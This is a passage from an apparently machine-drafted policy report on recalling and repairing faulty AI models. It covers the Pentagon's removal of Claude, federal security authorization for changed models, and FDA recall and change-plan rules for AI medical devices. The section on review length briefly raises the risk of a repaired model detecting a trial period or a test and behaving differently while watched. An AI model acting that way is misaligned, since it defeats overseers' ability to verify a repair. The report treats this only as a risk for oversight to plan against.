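People close to the work disagreed about how hard removal was. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American in March that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". In the same article, Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office took months. A former defense official later told the BBC that tools like Claude were not plug-and-play and that removing them after integration would be painful, according to 吳's *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (2026).

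They were probably describing different parts of the job. Loading new weights onto a server that already runs a similar model can take minutes. Security reviews, approvals and rebuilding the software around the model take far longer. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Palantir also had a reason to make the change sound easy, since it needed to reassure a customer whose contracts could be worth more than $1 billion.

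These people disagreed about replacing Claude, but none of them said that turning it off would take months. The civilian agencies that did not wait for a replacement cut access within days. For a recall, the 220 days are therefore best read as the time the Pentagon took while insisting on uninterrupted service.

Even a quick swap creates a risk afterwards. Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily), worried that it would increase at first. Analysts who had learned where Claude went wrong would keep checking for its mistakes while the new model made different ones.

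The accounts of when Maven stopped using Claude are harder to reconcile. On September 10, Michael told reporters that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. The BBC report describes the kind of work Maven does, such as sorting satellite and drone images and identifying possible targets, but does not name Maven as the system using Claude in October.

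Both accounts could be true if the remaining 10% included similar work on other systems, or if Maven had switched to a new default model but still let some users choose Claude. One of the accounts may also be wrong. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in showing that the department could manage without it, and the BBC's sources were anonymous. Maven's request logs for September would settle the question, but they are not public.

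Michael's 90% is also difficult to interpret because he introduced it with "I'd say" and did not explain whether he was counting systems, users or requests. He could have said 90% if nine of ten systems had moved, even if the tenth handled half of the requests. An official overseeing a recall should ask how many systems still run the model and how many requests each received the day before.

A Pentagon official confirmed to the BBC that the Defense Department had stopped using Anthropic's products. But in April, according to news reports cited by the district court, the department's National Security Agency had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model while other parts of the military were removing Claude. It is unclear whether the agency had also stopped by October, or whether the official was counting only the systems covered by the original order.

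## Getting a repaired or replacement model authorized for government use

After staff remove a faulty model, its users need a repaired version or a substitute, and the authorizing official must approve either one. Because an authorization to operate (ATO) covers a whole system, the official is usually deciding on a change to an already authorized system. This can take much less work than a first authorization, but the amount depends on whether the official considers the change significant.

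### How a changed model goes through the framework

NIST's Risk Management Framework has seven steps: the agency prepares, categorizes the system by the harm a breach could do, selects security controls, implements them, assesses them, authorizes the system and then monitors it (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025, *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process*). A control is a safeguard, such as encrypting stored data or recording every login. An approved system is already at the monitoring step, so a changed model starts there and goes back through the earlier steps only as far as the change requires.

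| Step | What staff do for a changed model |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Report the planned change and analyze its impact |
| Prepare | Usually nothing, unless the change brings in a new vendor or another authorizing official |
| Categorize | Check whether the new model will handle more sensitive data than the old one |
| Select | Add controls if the change creates new risks |
| Implement | Install the model in a test environment and update the security plan |
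| Assess | Retest the controls that the change affects |
| Authorize | Ask the official to accept the change, set conditions or require reauthorization |

The system owner, the office responsible for running it, normally makes the first judgment about how much a change matters. Its security staff write the impact analysis, and the authorizing official can disagree with it. An owner whose users have lost their model has an incentive to describe the repair as minor.

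NIST defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Its examples include an upgraded application and modified security controls, but these count only if they meet the definition. Carroll objects that the term is too vague to settle real cases. In Carroll's example, a drone-swarm program manager has a software update that operators in the field need. The manager can install it and hope the official agrees it was minor, or wait months for a review.

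The definition also fits misalignment badly. A retrained model might behave quite differently from the old one while running on the same server with the same connections and users. An official who looks only at security and privacy could reasonably call that change insignificant.

If the change is minor, the official can accept it at once and the existing ATO continues. If some risk remains, the official can accept the change with conditions, such as an expiry date or a requirement that a person approve each of the model's actions. DoD expects system owners to list unresolved security risks in a formal plan and track them until they are closed. If the change substantially alters the system's risk, the official can require reauthorization. Even then, staff can reuse earlier evidence for controls that the change does not affect.

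The recall notice may reopen the approval before any repair arrives. According to Porchia and Finkenstadt, an Air Force authorization to operate (ATO) lasts three years unless there is a major change to the system or an update about a risk or threat. A warning that the model is misaligned could be such an update.

### A filter, retrained weights and another vendor's model

The decisions in this table are estimates, because officials differ in how much risk they accept.

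| Repair | What staff would retest | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| New filter | The filter's code, the data it stores and what happens when it fails | Accept, perhaps with conditions |
| Retrained weights from the same developer | The file's origin and integrity, and the model's resistance to attack | Accept with conditions |
| Another vendor's model on the same platform | The same, plus the supplier, its supporting software and where the data goes | Accept with conditions or reauthorize |
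| Another vendor's model on a new platform | Nearly everything | Reauthorize |

A filter is the easiest repair to review, but it processes everything that passes through the model, including classified material. Staff need to know whether the filter keeps copies, and whether the model stops or keeps running without it if it crashes. A filter that the vendor updates remotely is a bigger change, because it needs a connection that the official may never have approved.

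Retrained weights might be authorized too easily. The new file looks much like the old one to a security assessor because it comes from the same developer and runs on the same software. Staff can compare its hash with the developer's to confirm that nobody altered it in transit, but a matching hash doesn't show whether retraining fixed the original fault or introduced another. The authorizing official could require the developer's test results for the original fault before accepting the file, and limit the model to low-risk tasks for the first few weeks.

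Another vendor's model brings a new supplier and often new supporting software. The replacement is much easier to approve if the system runs on a shared government platform. Carroll reports that such platforms can automatically satisfy more than 80% of the required controls for an application designed to run on them, leaving the rest to the system's own staff. A replacement that needs its own servers loses most of this advantage.

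### How long authorization takes

There is no reliable figure for how long the government takes to authorize a repaired model. Carroll searched public and internal government records for baseline data on authorizations to operate (ATOs) and found none for the whole process or any stage of it. People also measure the time from different starting points. Program managers count from the contract award, officials from the day they receive a complete file, and contractors from the day they learn what the official wants.

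Tony Brannum, an associate chief information officer at the Department of Agriculture, said at a conference covered by MeriTalk that federal approvals took an average of 210 days and that his department had cut some to as little as two months. The 210-day average is the nearest thing to a general figure, but MeriTalk did not report when the count started or ended, or whether the average included changes to approved systems. The two-month approvals were the department's fastest and may have been its simplest cases.

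A cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, cited by Carroll, found authorization timelines of up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or for access to the online portals that hold the required forms. These delays would matter less for a repair, because the program already has its accounts and knows its authorizing official.

The estimate of 12 to 18 months for certifying a replacement for Claude came from one person, Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security. He gave it to Reuters in March 2026, in a story that Air Force Times published as *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Saunders was describing certification when a new system replaces an existing one. Another contractor in the story said only that recertification could take months.

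Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* attributed a figure of up to 18 months to users inside the Defense Department, and applied it to all the work of retraining tools, rebuilding connections and revalidating systems. This appears to be Saunders's estimate with its source and meaning changed. Saunders had helped the military adopt AI chatbots, so the estimate deserves some weight, but the two versions should not be counted as independent estimates.

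The Pentagon stopped using Claude after about seven months, which suggests that the estimate of 12 to 18 months was too pessimistic for most of the work. It doesn't prove that the replacements were certified in seven months, because some users may have gone without one. One official told Reuters that staff were already doing some of Claude's tasks by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel, according to Air Force Times. Some of the delay was also unrelated to certification, because staff were deliberately slow to replace a tool they liked.

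Much of an ordinary authorization is spent waiting. In Carroll's example, an assessor has one to two weeks to review the system, and the assessment is complete about a month later. The file then sits in the authorizing official's queue for months before coming back because a document is missing. Some officials are responsible for hundreds of systems and have a handful of staff. Nick Polk, who directs cybersecurity at the White House budget office, said of the process, "Nobody ever says no, but nobody ever says 'yes'" (MeriTalk).

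Officials have little reason to approve a system quickly. They may be blamed if it is breached, but nobody holds them accountable for the consequences of a delay. Carroll illustrates those consequences with a former intelligence officer's story of critical fixes for known operational problems that were left waiting for approval. The story does not include the length of the wait or show that faster approval would have saved anyone.

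Slow authorization can also keep security improvements from users of classified systems. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that the company builds the same services for its commercial, government, secret and top secret clouds, but that the ATO process can hold back more secure designs in some of them. Similarly, even if a developer repaired a model for all its customers at once, commercial customers might get the safer version months before the military did.

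### Faster routes to approval

| Route | What it requires | Evidence that it shortens a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous authorization | An existing ATO, constant monitoring, active cyber defense and automated testing | Faster software updates, but no benchmark and nothing specific to models |
| Reciprocity | Another official's assessment and permission to read it | Little, because many programs end up starting again |
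| FedRAMP change notifications | A FedRAMP-approved cloud service and records of each change | Removes the wait for permission, but the time saved is unknown |
| The Pentagon's 2025 construct | Automation, critical controls and continuous monitoring | Too new to judge |
| Project Gatekeeper | Code that the Army's automated tools can test | No measured saving so far |
| Fielding deadlines | An order or a law | Targets, with no published results for repairs |

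Under continuous authorization, an official approves the process that builds, tests and releases software, so each new version does not need a separate decision. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, established the approach in 2018, and the Pentagon published department-wide criteria in 2024. Carroll finds that continuous authorization made updates significantly faster for programs that already had an authorization to operate (ATO). Programs that advertise results such as an "ATO in a day" have nearly always spent years building the necessary tools and relationships.

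Continuous authorization could work well for a filter, which is ordinary code, but it is harder to apply to model weights. Automated tools can check a weights file for hidden malicious code, but they cannot determine from the weights how the model will behave. The agency's approved process also begins when the file arrives, after the developer has retrained the model. An official who wanted to use continuous authorization for models would need to add behavioral tests, including one for the fault that caused the recall.

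Most agencies do not yet release software in hours or days. Participants in a 2026 roundtable, summarized in ATARC's *Zero Trust, Zero Delays*, described releases that fast as still in the future. This is weak evidence because the participants were anonymous and gave no measurements, but it agrees with Carroll's account of how rarely agencies achieve continuous monitoring.

#### Reciprocity

Reciprocity could speed up every approval of a repair except the first, if officials accepted the first official's test results. But they often want different controls and paperwork. They may not know that a reusable assessment exists, and the official who holds it has to approve access manually. In Carroll's example, an Army official reviews the Air Force's file, disagrees with the assessment and declines to authorize the system. The program manager then builds a new file, because appealing would take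 too long.

The problem has lasted for years. A 2023 review by the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had only partly carried out a recommendation to create a reciprocity process, according to Porchia and Finkenstadt. Reciprocity has a better chance than usual during a recall, because every affected official needs evidence about the same repair at the same time. The first office to test the repair could send its results and test cases to everyone on the list of affected systems, so that the others could check a sample themselves.

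#### FedRAMP's rules for significant changes

FedRAMP has made the clearest change to the rules. Its *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that cloud providers could adopt an optional process in which they notify the government of a change instead of requesting permission, as they had to under the older process.

The provider first has to classify the change. According to FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a change of certification class always needs a new assessment. Other significant changes are routine, adaptive or transformative. An adaptive change adjusts existing parts of the service, while a transformative one adds, replaces or removes major parts. By those definitions, a new filter or retrained weights would probably be adaptive and another vendor's model transformative.

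An earlier version of the rules, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, required notice within ten business days after the provider finished an adaptive change. Agencies could therefore be using a retrained model for two weeks before they heard about it. For a transformative change, the rules advised the provider to hire an outside assessor and required it to announce its plans at least 30 business days ahead. They also let providers make changes in an emergency and file the paperwork later, and a provider recalling a model would most likely need that provision.

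A 2025 FedRAMP draft left a loophole for repairs by not counting routine work to fix vulnerabilities as a significant change. If a provider treated misalignment as a vulnerability, it could replace the model's weights without formal notice. Agencies would get the repair quickly, but might not know they had a new model to test.

A provider under a corrective action plan may lose the fast route, because FedRAMP can order it to delay changes or submit them for approval in advance. This is sensible if the provider has been careless, but it could slow the repair that the plan requires. None of these rules applies to classified networks, where officials at the Pentagon and intelligence agencies decide what to authorize.

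#### The Pentagon's construct and the Army's Gatekeeper

The Pentagon announced its Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct in September 2025. Its ten principles include automation, reciprocity and a focus on the most important controls. Carroll considers it the most comprehensive reform so far but expects it to work best for cloud software that fits neatly onto an existing government platform, so it may help less with a model inside a drone.

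The Army opened Project Gatekeeper on October 23, 2026. Vendors submit code to the Army's software platform, which tests it against Army security standards and shows them what to correct. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, hopes companies will get "the green check mark" within minutes (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). For now, vendors need a Pentagon access card to log in.

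Gatekeeper could help a developer test a filter before an emergency and could save some of the time now lost when a file comes back with problems. The Army plans to add advanced AI models to Gatekeeper to help with security reports and decide which flaws to fix first. If one of them belonged to the recalled model family, the Army would have to remove it before using Gatekeeper's results to approve the repair.

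#### Deadlines for fielding new models

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office, in an AI strategy memo, to work out with vendors how to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). The memo also calls for rapid reciprocity and creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Program managers must design AI systems so that another company can replace a part without the main contractor's help, which could make it easier to replace a faulty model.

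The 30-day target would help most if the replacement were a new commercial model. It might not apply to a repaired version of a model made only for classified users, such as Claude Gov, because the 30 days start at public release and the developer may never release that version publicly. Hegseth also wrote in the order that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An authorizing official who wanted two more weeks to test a repair for misalignment would have to argue against that position.

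Section 1521 of the 2026 defense policy act requires the Pentagon to adopt mandatory timelines for authorizing cloud-hosted services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The House version left the number of days to the Pentagon's chief information officer, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’26 Defense Policy Bill Takes Aim at Speed* reported. The final act also requires written reasons for delays and a way to appeal them, Carroll writes, but it doesn't cover the intelligence agencies' officials.

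Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would go further, creating a framework for deploying AI systems within 30 days of public availability. The framework would cover only centrally managed platforms that serve several parts of the department. The AI office would have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update these systems, and report to Congress each year on its progress toward the 30-day goal. If the reports included those measurements, they could provide the benchmarks that Carroll could not find.

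By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the wider bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). It is unclear whether the final act will include the 30-day framework.

### The precedent of validated cryptographic software

Encryption software has had this problem for decades, because its official approval covers one exact version. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use a module (the part of a product that does the encrypting) that has passed testing under a standard called FIPS 140. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and NIST and its Canadian partner issue a certificate for that version on the computer systems the laboratory used. When the maker patches a flaw, the certificate doesn't cover the patched version. The agency then has to either keep running the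 flawed version or use one that isn't certified.

OpenSSL, a free encryption package used across the internet, had this problem in 2007. Its developers disclosed that their validated module produced random numbers that were easier to predict than they should have been, which can make encryption keys easier to guess. They knew how to fix the error, but the certificate covered only the flawed version.

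Full validation often takes more than a year, so the program offers an expedited route for changes that only fix publicly listed vulnerabilities. The laboratory examines the fix and retests the parts it affects instead of repeating the full validation. In January 2025, FedRAMP relaxed the rule further for cloud services, in effect accepting that a repaired module can be safer to use before it is certified than a certified version with a flaw. Its policy lets providers use updated versions of validated modules before the new versions have their own certificates.

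A similar expedited route would suit an AI filter. A laboratory could test the filter alone, confirm that it blocks the harmful actions and check that nothing else in the system has changed. The route would suit retrained weights less well, because retraining may alter every number in the model, whereas engineers can usually point to the lines of code that a cryptographic patch changes. There is also no established public list of misalignment faults, so somebody would first have to decide which faults qualify.

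### Whether a slow review is worth the wait

A rushed repair can do more damage than the fault it was meant to fix. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An update can also carry an attack. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, which thousands of organizations had installed. Both companies sent the updates through their normal channels, so checking the files' source would not have stopped either one. A recall gives an attacker an unusually good opportunity because dozens of offices are waiting for a new weights file and under pressure to install it quickly.

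But agencies may still be using the faulty model while officials review the repair. In the earlier example, an agency that kept its model running through a 210-day review could expect 42 serious incidents, compared with 12 during a 60-day review. The extra 150 days are worth it only if they prevent more than 30 incidents. If the longer review had a 5% chance of catching a serious new fault that the shorter one would miss, that fault would have to cause more than 600 incidents to justify the wait. A tampered model on a weapons network might do harm on that scale, but a slightly worse summarizing tool probably would not.

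For most repairs, this comparison favors a short review followed by a cautious release. The official could accept the repaired model for a small group of users, without access to other systems, while the full assessment continues. If the assessment found a problem, only that group would have to stop using it. This approach fails if the model can detect the trial period and behave differently during it, so the official shouldn't treat a first month without problems as proof that the repair worked.

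The case for a long review is weaker still because an ATO concerns security, so most of the review does not test for misalignment. The checks that might catch a tampered file or an insecure filter are worth keeping. But an agency could take seven months to retest controls without learning anything about whether the repaired model still pursues aims that nobody gave it.

Congress has started to deal with model testing separately. Its *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* requires the defense secretary to set up a team to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The team is also meant to enable rapid development and procurement, so its tests may face the same pressure for speed as the rest of the process. Until such tests are routine, an authorizing official can ask the developer to run the test case from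 the recall notice on the repaired model and report how often the model recognized the test. Staff could review the results in days, while the security assessment is still under way.

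## Recalling and repairing AI in medical devices

Medical device makers have a detailed recall procedure, which the owners of government systems lack. The FDA supervises recalls and decides whether a repaired device needs a new application. It has cleared 1,357 AI devices, 78% of them in radiology (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026).

Most of these devices examine scans or other signals for one narrow purpose, and their faults are mistakes. Device recalls are therefore useful evidence about correcting or replacing a faulty model, but poor evidence about misalignment.

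### From hazard evaluation to termination

The company that made the device usually starts the recall. Under the procedure in FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, a company that corrects or removes a product because it believes the product breaks the law must tell the agency immediately, but it can act before the agency replies.

FDA staff evaluate the health hazard by considering whether the fault has already hurt anyone, which patients face the greatest danger, how serious the harm could be and how likely it is. They then assign the recall to one of three classes. The hypothetical examples below concern a device that flags suspected strokes on brain scans.

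| Class | Legal test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of death or serious harm | The model stops flagging most large strokes |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Some flags arrive a few minutes late |
| III | Harm is unlikely | The screen shows the wrong version number |

The company also writes a recall strategy, which sets how far down the supply chain the recall reaches and whether the public needs a warning. It must consider how obvious the fault is to users. A missed stroke is not obvious, because the screen looks the same as it does for a healthy patient. The company must also consider whether hospitals can still get essential products, because a sudden withdrawal can cause harm.

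The action may be a removal, in which the company takes the device somewhere else, or a correction, which it makes where the device is. Under *General Provisions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a correction can be a repair, a modification, a new label or patient monitoring. A software update that a company sends to its devices is therefore a correction. It counts as a recall, even though nobody returns anything, if the FDA considers the faulty product illegal and would be prepared to take legal action over it.

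The company must report a correction or removal to the FDA within 10 working days if the action is meant to reduce a risk to health. According to eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*, the report must describe the fault, any injuries, the number of devices and the company's past and planned actions. It must also list the name, address and telephone number of every customer that received the device. If the fault is unlikely to harm anyone, the company only has to keep a record.

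The 10 days start when the company begins the correction, not when it learns of the fault. A company could investigate for six months and still file this report on time, although it might already have missed a separate deadline for reporting an injury.

Hospitals learn of the recall from a letter that identifies the product, explains the hazard and gives instructions. The FDA still lists telegrams as a way to send the notice, and suggests bold red type and a postage-paid reply card. Some form of reply card is worth keeping so the company can see which hospitals have not answered. Distributors must pass the notice on to their own customers.

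The company then checks whether customers received the notice and acted on it. Depending on the recall strategy, it may contact all of them, a smaller share above 10%, 10%, 2% or none. It also sends the FDA a status report, usually every two to four weeks, with the number of customers it notified, the number that replied and the number of devices it corrected.

The FDA terminates the recall in writing once it decides that the company has made all reasonable efforts and that it is reasonable to assume the devices have been corrected or removed. This does not guarantee that every device was found. A company can request termination but must include its latest figures.

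### Why companies begin most recalls

The company that makes a device has the design files, the customer list and often the server that delivers updates, so it can act faster than the FDA. It also has a legal incentive to act, because a recall is an alternative to a court case in which the government might seize the product. The FDA calls these recalls voluntary, but it may order one if the company refuses.

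The FDA can order a company to stop distributing a device and to tell hospitals to stop using it if the agency finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause death or serious harm. The agency must first give the company a chance to consult. After the order, the company can ask for a hearing or a change to the order, and the FDA may later amend it to require a recall. This sequence also makes sense for AI, because hospitals can stop using a model long before anyone agrees on how to repair it.

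The weakness of a company-led system is that the company may be slow to admit a fault. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) cites Philips' sleep apnea machines as an example of a recall that was slow to start. Philips announced the recall in June 2021 because foam inside the machines could break down and release particles. FDA inspectors later found company tests and assessments of the foam dating back to 2016. In March 2022 the agency ordered Philips to do more to notify patients.

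In 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled version 2.7 of its iPhone app for an insulin pump without customers having to return anything. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery and could shut the pump down. Tandem wrote to customers on March 26 and told them to install a corrected version. The FDA announced on May 8 that this was a Class I recall, with 224 reported injuries and no deaths. The fault was in ordinary software, but a company could replace a small AI model in a phone app the same way.

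The FDA's announcement came 43 days after Tandem's letter. Customers who had waited for the official recall class before updating would have spent six more weeks using an app that could stop their insulin.

### When a repair needs a new application

A company can start a recall without permission, but it may need permission for the repair. For devices that reach the market through clearance, this depends on whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2019 FDA discussion paper describes three kinds of software change that may require an application: changes that create or alter a risk of significant harm, changes to the safeguards against such harm, and changes that significantly affect the device's clinical function or performance.

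The answers below are typical, but the details of a device could change them.

| Repair | New application? |
|---|---|
| Fix a bug so that the device meets its cleared specification again | Usually not |
| Turn off an optional AI feature | Usually not, if the device remains safe and useful without it |
| Retrain the model to improve its accuracy | Usually, unless an authorized plan covers the change |
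| Install a different developer's model | Almost always |

The rule is stricter for the highest-risk devices, such as many implants, which need full premarket approval. Their makers generally need permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even slightly.

The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary clearance application within 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. For some changes to a company's own device, the target is 30 days. Both periods are shorter than many government authorizations take, but the company must first collect data and write the application.

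### How a change control plan works

A company can avoid that wait if it described the repair to the FDA in advance. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency authority to approve a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as part of a device's application. The company can then make the changes listed in an approved plan without applying again. The agency published its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Plans can cover devices on all three main routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

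A plan has three parts.

- The description of modifications lists each change and the performance the company expects from it.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will make and test each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks, including the effect of making several changes together.

In the December 2024 version, the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that a company can test. Suitable changes include retraining a model on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. The company should also specify how often it expects to update the model, whether the updates will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version. A model that adapts separately to each hospital is harder to recall, because the company may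 have hundreds of versions to check.

The protocol covers data, retraining, testing and delivery. The test data must be independent of the training data and should usually come from several hospitals. The company sets the passing scores before it makes the change. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) says that the retraining section should also identify what triggers retraining, and that the delivery section should explain how the company will update labels, train users and monitor the new version.

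If a modified model fails its tests and the company cannot resolve the failure, the company must record the failure and must not release the change. The company may test again if it resolves the problem or finds a cause unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable if, for example, someone labeled the test scans incorrectly, but a company under pressure could also use it to keep testing until a model passes.

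The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change. It should cover bias as well as physical harm, because retraining can improve results on average but worsen them for some patients. Baumhardt notes that the company must also explain how one change affects another. A model retrained for a new scanner, for instance, might perform worse after a later update for children's scans.

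The guidance is not binding, but a company must follow its own plan once the FDA has authorized it. If a device departs from that plan, the FDA generally considers it adulterated and misbranded, and can ask a court to stop sales or seize the product.

### If the model starts missing strokes

Suppose the maker of the stroke device has an authorized plan that requires the model to flag at least 90% of real strokes (its sensitivity) and leave at least 85% of stroke-free scans unflagged (its specificity). The plan allows the company to retrain the model if sensitivity falls below 90%.

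Over three months, hospitals confirm 400 strokes, of which the model flagged 344. Its measured sensitivity is 86%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 89%, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall from the required 90%. At this rate the model would miss 140 of every 1,000 strokes, compared with the 100 allowed. A single hospital might not have noticed the problem. If it saw only 40 strokes and the model flagged 34, the interval would run from about 71% to 93%, which includes 90%.

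The company finds that a software upgrade on one make of scanner has changed the images. It writes to hospitals at once, telling them not to give unflagged scans a lower priority. It then retrains the model on images from the upgraded scanners and tests it on separate scans from several hospitals.

| Test result | Sensitivity | Specificity | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both limits | 93% | 88% | Release the model under the plan |
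| Finds more strokes but raises too many false alarms | 93% | 82% | Keep working on it, or submit a new application |

The plan should specify the size of the test as well as the passing score. If the model flags 372 of 400 strokes, its sensitivity is 93%, with a confidence interval of about 90% to 95%. If the test included only 100 strokes, the same percentage would leave a real chance that the repaired model was still below the limit.

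If the test succeeds, the PCCP shortens restoration by removing the need for a new application, but the company would probably still have to report the correction to the FDA. eCFR's *General Provisions* exempts improvements from reporting if they neither reduce a health risk nor correct a violation that may pose one. This repair would reduce a health risk, because the old version was missing strokes.

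Even with the plan, someone had to compare the model's results with the final diagnoses to detect the fault, and hospitals had to share that information with the company. If hospitals sent only complaints, the company would hear only about the missed strokes that doctors happened to notice.

### Whether a plan could include a rollback or another model

The FDA's list of suitable changes does not include rolling back a model or replacing it with another, but the FDA says the list is not complete. A rollback is easier to fit into a plan than a replacement. Returning to the version the FDA originally cleared should rarely need a new application, because the agency has already accepted that device. If the company instead returns to a later version made under the plan, that version has already passed the plan's tests.

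The plan should still require a new test before a rollback, because in the stroke example the scanner upgrade might affect the earlier model just as badly. The rule might be to restore the earlier version if the current one falls below 90% and the earlier one scores at least 90% on recent scans. The company would also need to keep the old software and check that it still runs on hospitals' machines.

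Replacing the model with another is harder. A company could submit a second model with fixed weights, test results and instructions for switching to it. The FDA might accept this because the replacement is specific and testable, and the device would keep the same intended use. It would be much less likely to accept a plan to install any future model that passes the test, because reviewers would not know how that model worked or what new faults it might introduce.

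A plan that names a standby model would also have to cover later changes. If the company retrained its main model for a new scanner but did not retrain the standby, the standby might fail when hospitals needed it. The impact assessment is a natural place to address this, because it already has to consider how changes affect one another.

The company cannot add either option during the emergency without another review. Changing an authorized plan generally requires a new marketing submission, although a shorter application may be enough for some cleared devices. Companies can discuss a plan with the FDA beforehand, but the agency does not authorize it then, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It is therefore best to include a rollback in the original application.

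### What studies of AI device recalls have found

The best-known study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025), compared the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall database in November 2024. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) statistically analyzed the time from authorization to recall. Chen and colleagues compared the causes of AI device recalls with those for other devices.

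| Study | Devices | Recalls | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 devices, 182 events | 43.4% of events came within a year of clearance |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 devices | Median of 458 days from authorization to recall |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | 162 events | Software design caused 42% of events |

Lee and Chen counted recall events rather than recalled devices, and one device can have several recalls. Ren and colleagues took their sample from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). That paper had already reported the same 43 recalled devices and median of 1.2 years, so the two papers should count as one source for those numbers.

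Lee and colleagues' finding that recalls come early appears sound. They estimated the share of devices that would remain unrecalled over time, using a method that accounts for devices cleared too recently to have had a late recall. Without this adjustment, a simple count can exaggerate early recalls. By their estimate, 3.4% of devices are recalled within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two-fifths of the five-year risk falls in the first year.

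Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Public companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon, but this explanation is uncertain. Public companies may also sell to more hospitals, which would give more people a chance to notice a fault.

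A Department of Health and Human Services spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency "is not able to confirm" the study's figures. That alone is little reason to doubt them, because the study used public FDA records that other researchers can check.

Ren and colleagues also found weak evidence that devices without clinical testing are recalled more often. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. In the full statistical model, missing information about clinical studies was associated with an estimated 39% higher recall rate, but the plausible range ran from a 16% decrease to a 252% increase. With only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 possible factors, the data were too limited to establish whether clinical testing and recalls are linked.

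The clearest difference was that companies recalled 12.1% of devices with their own hardware but 2.1% of software sold alone. Some recalls of AI devices may therefore have had little to do with the AI, since a scanner can also have a loose cable or an overheating part.

Chen and colleagues found that software caused 46% of recalls of AI devices, compared with 9% of recalls across all cleared devices. Their figures rely on causes that companies reported to the FDA, in categories that don't distinguish a badly trained model from a bug in the surrounding program. Companies were still investigating another 23% of the AI recalls. We therefore can't tell from these totals how often the model itself was at fault.

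Public databases are also an incomplete warning system. Ren and colleagues searched safety notices from 18 European countries and US reports of device problems, and found no match for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some reports may have used a different product name, but a hospital relying on these databases would apparently have had no warning of about half the recalls.

### How long a device recall takes

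The studies give no reliable figure for the time between a company's discovery of a fault and its notice to hospitals. Ren's study counts from the day the FDA authorized the device, so its median of 458 days includes any months when the device worked properly and any delay in finding and reporting the fault. For half of the recalled devices, the interval was between 263 and 1,092 days. To separate these periods, researchers would need the date each company first learned of the problem. Under the regulations, companies are already asked to give that date when they tell the FDA about a recall.

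There is a little more evidence about the time from notice to completion. In Lee and colleagues' study, 108 of the 182 recall events were still open at the end of the study, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. These figures overstate the time patients spend with faulty devices. Almost every hospital might install an update within a week, while the company could take months to collect replies and the FDA could take longer to close the file. Some of the open recalls had also begun only recently.

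The open cases still indicate a problem. After three years, a company should be able to show that it has corrected the devices or explain why it cannot. For a networked AI device, the company could check each machine's software version automatically instead of waiting for a reply card. The recall database would be more useful if it gave separate dates for the first notice, the correction of 90% of devices and the correction of the last known device.

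### How Europe handles corrections

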